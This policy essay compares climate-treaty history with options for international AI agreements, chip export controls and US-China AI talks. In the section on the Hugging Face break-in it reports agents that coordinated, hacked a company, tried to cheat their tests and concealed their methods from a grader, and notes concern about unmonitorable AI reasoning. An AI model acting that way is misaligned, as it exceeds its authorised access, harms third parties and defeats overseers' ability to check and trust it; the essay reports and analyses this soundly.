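| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | None; even 10% leaves some regions out |

Nordhaus illustrates the incentive with the United States, assuming that all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Joining would leave the country $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff. Most of the change, $36.7 billion, comes from tariffs that the United States could itself impose on countries still outside, a gain that would shrink as they joined. The other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the other members' tariffs.

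The $100 target failed because cutting emissions that deeply was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which did little harm with so few members imposing it. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower than it would have been with a $50 target. Trade penalties can therefore support a fairly shallow limit much more easily than a deep one.

Countries with carbon-heavy economies were the most reluctant. Canada joined in 88% of all the combinations with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%. These results also depend on the assumption that non-members do not retaliate. In reality, if China faced a tariff on everything it sold, it would very likely impose one of its own.

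### The European border charge

No group of governments has formed such a club. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began to impose costs on imports in January 2026, comes closest. It is meant to stop factories from moving abroad to escape Europe's carbon price. Bourany (2024), whose economic model builds on Nordhaus's club, counts such moves among the effects that encourage free riding.

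The charge applies to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at the price European factories pay for permits, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. If making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €80, the full charge would be €160. The EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws free permits from its own factories, so importers pay 2.5% of the full amount for 2026 and all of it from 2034.

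India, China and other exporters call the charge protectionism. They also argue that it violates the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, because an Indian steelmaker pays as much per tonne of emissions as a German one and the money goes to Europe. Russia began a case against it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. The EU replies that it charges foreign producers no more than its own.

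The charge gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, since they can then keep the money. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, although it had planned to do so for years. The pressure is much weaker than in Nordhaus's club, because the charge covers only a few goods. A country that sells little steel to Europe can ignore it, and one that sells more can send its cleanest steel there and the rest elsewhere.

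### Selling chips only to members

Advanced chips are better suited to a Montreal-style ban than steel is. Under one draft treaty against superintelligence, members could sell AI chips and the machines that make them only to each other. Members would normally approve chip sales but would examine machine sales more closely, because chips go out of date in a few years, whereas a country could join, use the machines to build its own chip industry and then leave. If this were not enough, members could also refuse to rent computing power to outsiders or to let them use AI models over the internet.

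A chip ban would need very few suppliers to take part. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. By one count, only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when the ozone hole appeared, which also made a ban easier to enforce. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands might be enough for a chip ban to start hurting countries that refuse to join, whereas the ten-country example needed seven members.

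These countries could put strong pressure on governments that want data centres but cannot make chips. So far the United States has mostly used that power for other purposes. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States significantly relaxed its chip controls on the United Arab Emirates, and that it is unclear what the US received in return. A treaty that offered chips as a reward for restraint would lose much of its appeal if countries could get the chips anyway.

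Commercial interests also differ between the two cases. A CFC maker that lost its customers outside the protocol could sell them a substitute, but a chipmaker that gives up a customer loses the sale, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the ban.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

A chip ban would need to influence China more than any other country. Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed a bargain in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI. They argue that Washington should be ready to threaten to severely slow China's AI development, and should use that threat to win a deal that binds both countries. They reject a deal to limit the pace of development that would keep China in second place for good.

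Chips are the obvious thing to restrict. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls computing power China's main chokepoint in the AI race, but says it will remain one only if American and allied policy preserves it. The size of the threat to restrict chips depends on how much difference export controls would make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies.

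| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese firms rent American computing power | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and renting | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip factories do badly, strict controls would leave Chinese firms in 2030 with about 70% less computing power, relative to the United States, than the lenient policy would. If the factories do well, the difference falls to about 40%. Domestic chips would therefore weaken the American threat of strict controls without removing it. On these estimates, Beijing also has a reason to put off any deal until it knows how well its factories will do, and Washington has a reason to seek one soon.

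Beijing is already preparing for the threat. China's internet regulator told companies in 2025 not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. People who favour looser controls, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argue that tighter controls only speed up China's move to self-reliance. The Asia Society says the dispute is unsettled, and that the other side thinks it prudent to limit China's access even as the economic cost rises. China was pursuing independence in chips before the controls began, so the controls can explain at most part of its effort.

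Supporters of the controls also argue that no country gives up its leverage before a negotiation. With equal access to chips, they say, China would be well placed to race and have less reason to agree to a pause. This is a sound argument, but leverage produces a deal only if the other side believes the pressure will end when it complies. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that met the limits could trade freely even if it never joined. Washington has not linked its chip controls to a safety standard that China could meet. The controls' declared purpose is to preserve an American lead, so Chinese officials can easily read any attached safety condition as another form of containment.

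The people who most want a slower pace may strengthen that impression. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls argue that if AI that can improve itself is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. To Beijing, this could look like American companies choosing their own speed while Washington imposes one on China. A mutual deal like the one Salib and Goldstein want would have to limit American laboratories too, just as the first members of the Montreal Protocol gave up CFCs themselves.

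Washington has also shown that it will give up leverage for money. According to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, it first allowed AI chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, then later approved a stronger chip, the H200. China can restrict supplies too. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes Washington's softer line on technology mainly to alarm at China's controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. Nordhaus's assumption that nobody retaliates would be a poor guide to a contest over chips.

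### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

The leader in a technology race could instead share some of its discoveries with a rival that agrees to give up the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses this bargain, with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as its precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb, several of which could have built one within a decade, insisted on help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for signing. Some scholars doubt that this was a bargain, and some studies find that civilian nuclear aid makes a country more likely to seek weapons.

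In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Each discovery has everyday uses and might be the breakthrough that ends the race and leaves the loser worse off. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The leader doesn't have to share the final breakthrough. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents. If the laggard starts its own research or the leader stops sharing, the race resumes.

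When the stakes are high and the everyday benefits of AI are moderately large, the pact holds only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind prefers to race because its chance of winning is good enough. If it is three or more behind, the leader expects to win anyway and stops sharing. In a version of the example where losing is less harmful, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

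If the everyday benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a pact, and if they are very large, both states race however wide the gap is. The pact also works only if each new discovery has a small chance of being the breakthrough, so that the laggard can expect many years of shared technology.

Sharing knowledge with a laggard can persuade it to stop research when cash payments would fail. If the leader paid cash, the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement. In other cases only cash works, mainly because a growing gap makes the laggard less likely ever to return to the race.

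The pact can sometimes hold without perfect inspections. Stafford and Trager found that it held for some parameter values in two versions of their model, one where the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research and one where the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. A laggard has little reason to cheat, for example, if the breakthrough is far off or if accidents are likely and severe.

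The United States and China may not meet these conditions. China is close behind, by about seven months, but nobody can convert months into the discoveries used in the model, so it is unclear whether China is too close to settle. A bigger problem is that the breakthrough must be distant, and Rhodium Group thinks that AI able to build its successors without human help may be near. China would also have to accept permanent second place, which Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse. In the model, a laggard settles because what it receives is worth more to it than its chance of winning, but a government that considers defeat intolerable may refuse any offer.

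The leader could also let the laggard use its AI systems without explaining how they work, for instance through an online service. This would avoid handing over knowledge with military uses. But the leader could cut off access at any time, and the laggard would fall further behind while it relied on that access, so the arrangement might break down in the same way as cash payments.

### What restraint would cost

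Shared benefits are a simpler offer to the many countries that are not racing to build advanced AI. A treaty could give them computing power, AI systems and training in return for inspections of their data centres and a promise not to host forbidden projects. These countries would give up little, since they could have built few of those projects anyway, and companies would have fewer places to escape the limits. Such an offer might win broad membership without influencing the two countries that matter most.

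Nobody knows how large a payment would be enough for the United States and China. The Multilateral Fund could calculate what it owed because a refrigerator factory that stopped using CFCs went on making refrigerators, and the fund paid the difference in cost. An AI laboratory that stops at an agreed limit has no equivalent product to sell in place of the systems it doesn't build. Its government gives up profits, scientific advances and possibly military power, none of which it can estimate well. The AI industry is also far larger than the CFC business ever was. Nvidia alone had sales of about $130 billion in its 2025 financial year.

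Developing countries valued the extra time the Montreal Protocol gave them to comply, but extra time would be even harder to grant in an AI agreement. Developing countries' use of CFCs could grow for ten years without undoing what rich countries had achieved. If China had ten more years than the United States to comply with a limit on frontier AI, it could use that time to take the lead.

DuPont's example offers some hope, because it looked seriously for CFC substitutes only when it expected regulation. A credible limit on the most dangerous AI systems might likewise push laboratories towards narrower ones that are nearly as profitable, such as tools for drug design. Substitution may be harder for AI, though, because chemists needed a gas that cooled a refrigerator as well as a CFC did, while much of the value that AI companies are pursuing lies in the general ability that makes their systems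 dangerous.

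## Whether AI leaves time for slow agreement

Payments, trade rules and inspections all take years to negotiate. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement 23 years after the framework convention and 27 years after founding the IPCC. AI negotiators would have to move much faster, or do much of the slow work before governments are ready to agree.

### Two clocks

The complexity of the tasks that AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to the UN's scientific panel, as quoted in Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that pace, task complexity would grow between 35-fold (about five doublings) and 512-fold (nine doublings) during a three-year negotiation. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises by about 2% in three years.

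Some environmental negotiations were quicker than the one that led to Paris. The table applies the panel's rates to three of them.

| Negotiation | Time taken | Growth in AI task complexity over that time |
|---|---|---|
| First American proposal to the joint announcement with China, 2014 | 9 months | 2 to 5 times |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol, 1985–87 | 30 months | 20 to 180 times |
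| Berlin conference to Kyoto Protocol, 1995–97 | 32 months | 24 to 256 times |

Two governments negotiating in private can apparently keep up with AI, at least roughly. But the 2014 announcement was only a statement of intentions, and an AI agreement with inspections would take longer.

These growth figures do not measure danger. Researchers often judge a task's complexity by how long a skilled person would need to do it. On that measure, a system that can now do a day's work could do about seven weeks' work after 35-fold growth and about two years' work after 512-fold growth. That is a large change, but nobody can say that the system would then be 512 times as harmful as it is now. A system needs little capability to help with fraud, while other harms may become possible suddenly. Much also depends on who can use a system and what safeguards it has. The trend may also slow, since the panel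 expects that shortages of energy and good data could hold AI back.

The 2% figure for carbon dioxide, however, understates the harm of delay. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so three more years of emissions cause warming that later governments cannot easily undo.

The United States and China could also suspend their largest training runs while they negotiated, which would make a long negotiation much less harmful. No government could suspend the use of fossil fuels during climate talks. But the AI talks would be about something close to a suspension, so the two governments would have to settle the hardest question first.

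### Drafting early or organising for the long run

In an essay published just after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Perlo concludes that AI summits cannot follow the path of the climate conferences. At the first of those conferences, in Berlin, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, urged governments not to let disagreement make them "close their eyes". The Kyoto Protocol followed within three years, but the Paris Agreement took another 18. Perlo wanted the next AI summit to open serious talks on binding agreements and to draft text that governments could use once severe risks became concrete. Perlo answers the objection that climate talks were slow because warming is slow by arguing that the resulting agreements are still inadequate and that AI will develop faster than diplomacy normally moves.

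The early climate talks showed that governments can negotiate before scientists agree. Drafting a treaty before governments agree is riskier. Kyoto's text did not meet the U.S. Senate's conditions, and the United States never joined. Perlo partly concedes this, blaming overly optimistic negotiators who misjudged what politicians at home would ratify. The United States or China could likewise stay out of an AI treaty unless their own officials had helped to draft it.

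Steve Newman draws a very different lesson in the 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Newman thinks that panic is a poor strategy and that people worried about AI should build the conditions for solving the problem rather than expect to solve it now. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when Newman wrote, so campaigners in the 1970s could not have won the climate policies that governments later adopted. But they could set up lasting organisations, win over the public and get to know politicians.

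Newman's main example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy in the United States. Groups that had spent years on climate policy supplied many of its better provisions. For AI, Newman recommends building similar groups and seeking early victories, even minor ones. For example, if engineers found a reliable way to mark AI-generated content, governments could require companies to use it, and the public would get used to the idea that AI needs rules.

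The Inflation Reduction Act is weaker evidence for patient work now than it was in 2023, because Congress cut short many of its tax credits in 2025. Decades of effort won a law that lasted about three years in its original form. Newman's advice also assumes that AI's really serious risks lie in the medium and long term. AI may move much faster than climate change, as Newman acknowledges, in which case safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow AI down. Newman also doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power became cheaper than coal.

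Perlo and Newman disagree about urgency, but each needs part of what the other recommends. A draft treaty soon goes out of date unless some organisation keeps revising it, and officials are unlikely to use it at short notice if they do not know the people who wrote it. But an organisation that plans to spend decades changing public opinion would have little to offer if governments suddenly wanted a treaty next month.

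### Crisis as a shortcut

Governments sometimes want a treaty quickly. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster. They expect no binding limits on frontier AI under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first, and they advise governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this.

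The Chernobyl nuclear accident is one of their examples. In September 1986, five months after the reactor exploded, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. The complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles in about five months, so diplomacy at that speed could keep up. But neither convention set rules for running reactors. A convention on nuclear safety came only in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on national reports that other members review, rather like the Paris Agreement.

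The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to deeper changes. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the world's financial system, and bank regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that these efforts succeeded because banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

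Covid-19 did far more harm, with over 7 million recorded deaths, but produced few lasting arrangements for international cooperation. Governments argued about the disease's origin, competed for vaccines and often distrusted the experts. In 2017, the WannaCry attack used malicious software to lock more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain strengthened its cyber authorities in response, but little changed internationally because no international body had the power to take charge.

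From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a shock is most likely to produce durable rules if:

- the problem is undeniable, as when infrastructure fails or people die;
- it harms all the major powers about equally, so that none can blame another or gain an advantage;
- it falls in a field where people already respect technical experts;
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

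A few cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, but they suggest roughly what a sufficient AI shock would look like. If faulty AI systems froze payments in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day, all four conditions might hold. But governments would probably respond with rules for AI in banking, because after a disaster they tend to regulate whatever failed. Limits on frontier AI would more likely follow an accident at a frontier laboratory that damaged both the United States and China. It would also have to be clear to both countries that the accident was not an attack by the other, which would be difficult if the damage spread through computer networks.

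Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, written in advance in separate parts that governments can combine to suit the emergency. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. The precedent supports writing drafts early, as Perlo wants, but it is weaker evidence about crises because no sudden disaster preceded the amendment.

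Climate change is a warning against relying on disasters to force action. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a practitioner, says campaigners often hoped for a crisis big enough to do so. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the floods in Pakistan in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 have not led to action in proportion to the problem. To explain this, the essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas all at once. Climate campaigners had disasters and ideas, but for a long time they lacked a movement strong enough to pressure governments.

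### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of this reasoning for AI came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately, in most cases without internet access. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports figures that Chris Painter, president of the independent evaluator METR, gave to senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to cheat on their tests, and spent days trying to disguise what they had done.

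The direct damage was fairly limited. The agents obtained some private data and login details from Hugging Face and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

OpenAI had earlier warnings that it did not act on. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts about nine weeks from the first sign of trouble, on 26 May, to the end of the experiments. Monitoring tools raised further alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the company resumed testing two days after the July alert. OpenAI replies that the people who handled that alert did not know how significant the agents' earlier messages were. Two rival governments could easily lose more time than this one company did.

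The company has since promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring and slower development where its safeguards fall behind. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. The break-in was probably only one reason for the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the new interest in a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capability, and adds that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

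*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials judged that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had chosen that law over a stricter bill, which he vetoed in 2024. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that in September 2026, amid alarm over AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill.

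Newsom also signed two laws on independent AI audits that month, though Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) does not connect them with the break-in. One of the laws does not bar unregistered auditors until January 2029. At the UN panel's rates, AI tasks will be roughly 16 to 128 times as complex by then as when he signed.

The main result in Washington has been questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators of both parties demanded information from the company. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. At the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

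The hearing also showed how quickly a shock can lead to an argument about China. Republican Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did, and Democrat Gary Peters worried that the United States would fall behind if China set no similar limits. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate without controls.

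Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Wu does not attribute the agreement to the break-in, so the timing only suggests a connection. Such a channel resembles the first Chernobyl convention, since governments can warn each other of accidents without accepting limits on what they build.

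None of these measures limits how capable a system a laboratory may build. This is roughly what one would expect from Wilkinson and colleagues' four conditions. Cybersecurity experts have authority, and they already had ways of responding to a break-in. But the known harm fell mainly on two companies rather than on all the major powers, and no international body could take charge.

People also disagreed about what had happened. Some called the agents rogue, while others pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from managers who could have stopped the tests. They may well be right about who was responsible, but on their account the break-in is a reason to hold one company liable, which does not require a treaty. The climate practitioner thinks a broad movement was again missing, and that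 without one, attention fades after the first shock.

### Whether there will be a second chance

A government that ignores one flood can still act after the next, although some of the damage is permanent. It might not be able to act after the worst AI failure. Newman accepts that AI could in the worst case kill everyone, and that a sudden leap in capability might leave no time to notice the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents were warning shots and that "next time, we may not be so lucky". Waiting for a crisis is a reasonable plan only if the crisis is severe enough to change governments' minds but still leaves them in control.

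One reply is that smaller AI incidents are already frequent, so governments will get repeated warnings. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that companies or outside researchers have since disclosed. If governments had to report such incidents to one another, they could learn from them without waiting for a disaster. The reporting threshold would have to be low, because California's threshold missed the best-known case so far. Senator Andy Kim pointed out that many incidents may never become public.

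Frequent warnings have not been enough for climate policy, but they became clearer as temperatures rose, whereas warnings from AI may become harder to read. The agents in July were already trying to hide their methods from an automated grader, and more capable ones might hide them from people. Liu reports that when Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months". The year before, researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in a way they could not fully follow, and they still have no reliable method for monitoring such systems.

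## Whether the United States and China are converging on AI

If incidents like the Hugging Face break-in can push governments towards common limits, the first signs should come from Washington and Beijing. American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at five meetings since November 2023, and their officials have held at least two rounds of talks on it. Convergence means a shared limit, where both governments accept the same restriction and each can complain if the other breaks it. Talks and domestic rules may prepare the way for one, but officials can talk without agreeing to anything, and each government can regulate its own companies for its own reasons.

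### From Beijing's cold shoulder to Lima

The United States approached China first about AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy at President Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the Americans "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented American export controls and did not want to discuss safety while the two countries were competing so hard. Gewirtz thinks they relented because other countries expected the two leading powers to lead, and because China would give up little by talking. Concern for its image may have similarly moved China on climate after Copenhagen, but there it went on to make a promise about its emissions.

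China signed the Bletchley Park declaration on 1 November 2023. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

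The delegations reflected what each government wanted from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans saw the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk, while the Chinese saw it as a way to steady the whole relationship, "somewhat similar to past climate dialogues". A dialogue that exists partly to show goodwill is easy to suspend when relations sour, as when China suspended the climate talks in 2022.

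In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before official talks resumed in 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

### Two years without talks, then Mythos

The Geneva channel ended with the change of president in January 2025. Trump's officials dismissed AI safety, and Gewirtz recalls Vice-President JD Vance and others openly mocking it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a participant in the handover who urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue but found the team uninterested. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers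 went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

Attitudes in Washington changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic began briefing officials on Claude Mythos, a model that had found security holes experts had missed for decades. Before Trump went to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel, which American officials attributed to alarm about Mythos in both capitals. Gewirtz thinks officials learned from the model that each advance in AI capability also makes their own country more vulnerable.

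Beijing's reaction was less clear. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that some people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy found it shaken, while others heard that Mythos was just another cybersecurity problem. The United States seemed to Sheehan to be pushing for the talks.

Mythos made AI risk, which had seemed distant, look like an immediate domestic problem, much as smog in Beijing did for climate change. However, a government can patch its software without restraining its AI laboratories.

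### Three summits in 2026

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers need to work together.

The first official talks took another four months to arrange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side, and few people expected much. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

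Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, this first dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations. That puts AI on a busy agenda with senior people present, which the Geneva talks lacked. It also ties the dialogue to a trade relationship that could turn hostile again, since the current tariff truce expires in January 2027.

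Xi arrived in Washington that week. On the morning of their meeting, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In public, at least, Xi disagreed, urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

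Two days later, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Governments that publish different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology may also differ about more important things.

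The dialogue's next round was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round as set for that month.

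### An alert channel without published rules

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Kevin Rudd, the global head of the Asia Society, said he understood that it was working by early October, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

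Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, said the November round still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. It also called for the two sides to agree first on what makes a risk "major" or a loss of control "severe".

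The break-in at Hugging Face shows how difficult these questions are. OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of an alert in July, so a government that waited until an incident was clearly serious might warn its rival too late. If governments instead reported every suspicious event, each would reveal weaknesses in its leading companies' systems that the other could exploit.

A crisis channel also helps only if the other side answers. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the military crisis line after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI accident could easily come at a similar moment. One Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety China, a newsletter, warns that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate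 attack. The government would then most need to hear from the other side, but might be least willing to answer.

CCTV News compares the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline makes a rivalry safer without requiring either side to hold back, and the two countries did not agree to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972.

### Human control of weapons

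The two governments have come closest to a shared limit in military AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond Lima, where the two countries' presidents affirmed human control only for nuclear weapons and, according to CCTV News, a prudent and responsible approach to other military uses of AI.

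The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement, only that Xi called for better communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese side may have omitted a point that both presidents accepted, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as an agreement. Until Beijing confirms his version, it is hard to treat the understanding as a limit that either side could hold the other to.

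Its scope is also unclear. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and later of major operations, and many military decisions fit only the first description. "Involved" could also mean very little. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence just in time and found that an analyst had produced it with AI. Humans were involved throughout, but most had relied on the chatbot's answer.

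Even the Lima statement was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because each government promised to go on doing what it already did. American policy had required human control of nuclear launch decisions since 2022, and China had shown no sign of planning to hand them to a computer. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check that it is keeping the promise.

### Rules that China makes for itself

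China regulates AI more heavily than the United States, but mostly for other reasons. Companies must register their models and put them through official tests. The early rules dealt with what people could read and say online, and later ones cover labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents.

Loss of control is a newer concern. In 2024 two organisations under China's internet regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a roadmap for thinking about risks and writing technical standards. Sheehan describes it as very general, with little about AI safety as Western researchers use the term. Version 2.0, published in 2025, gives more attention to misuse, loss of control and lost jobs. When Sheehan asked people involved what the change meant, they said safety was now on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

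Since then, officials have set up a working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

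The essay is good evidence that the subject has become respectable in Beijing, but weaker evidence about policy. The Chinese government had also acknowledged the harm from global warming before it resisted emission targets in Copenhagen.

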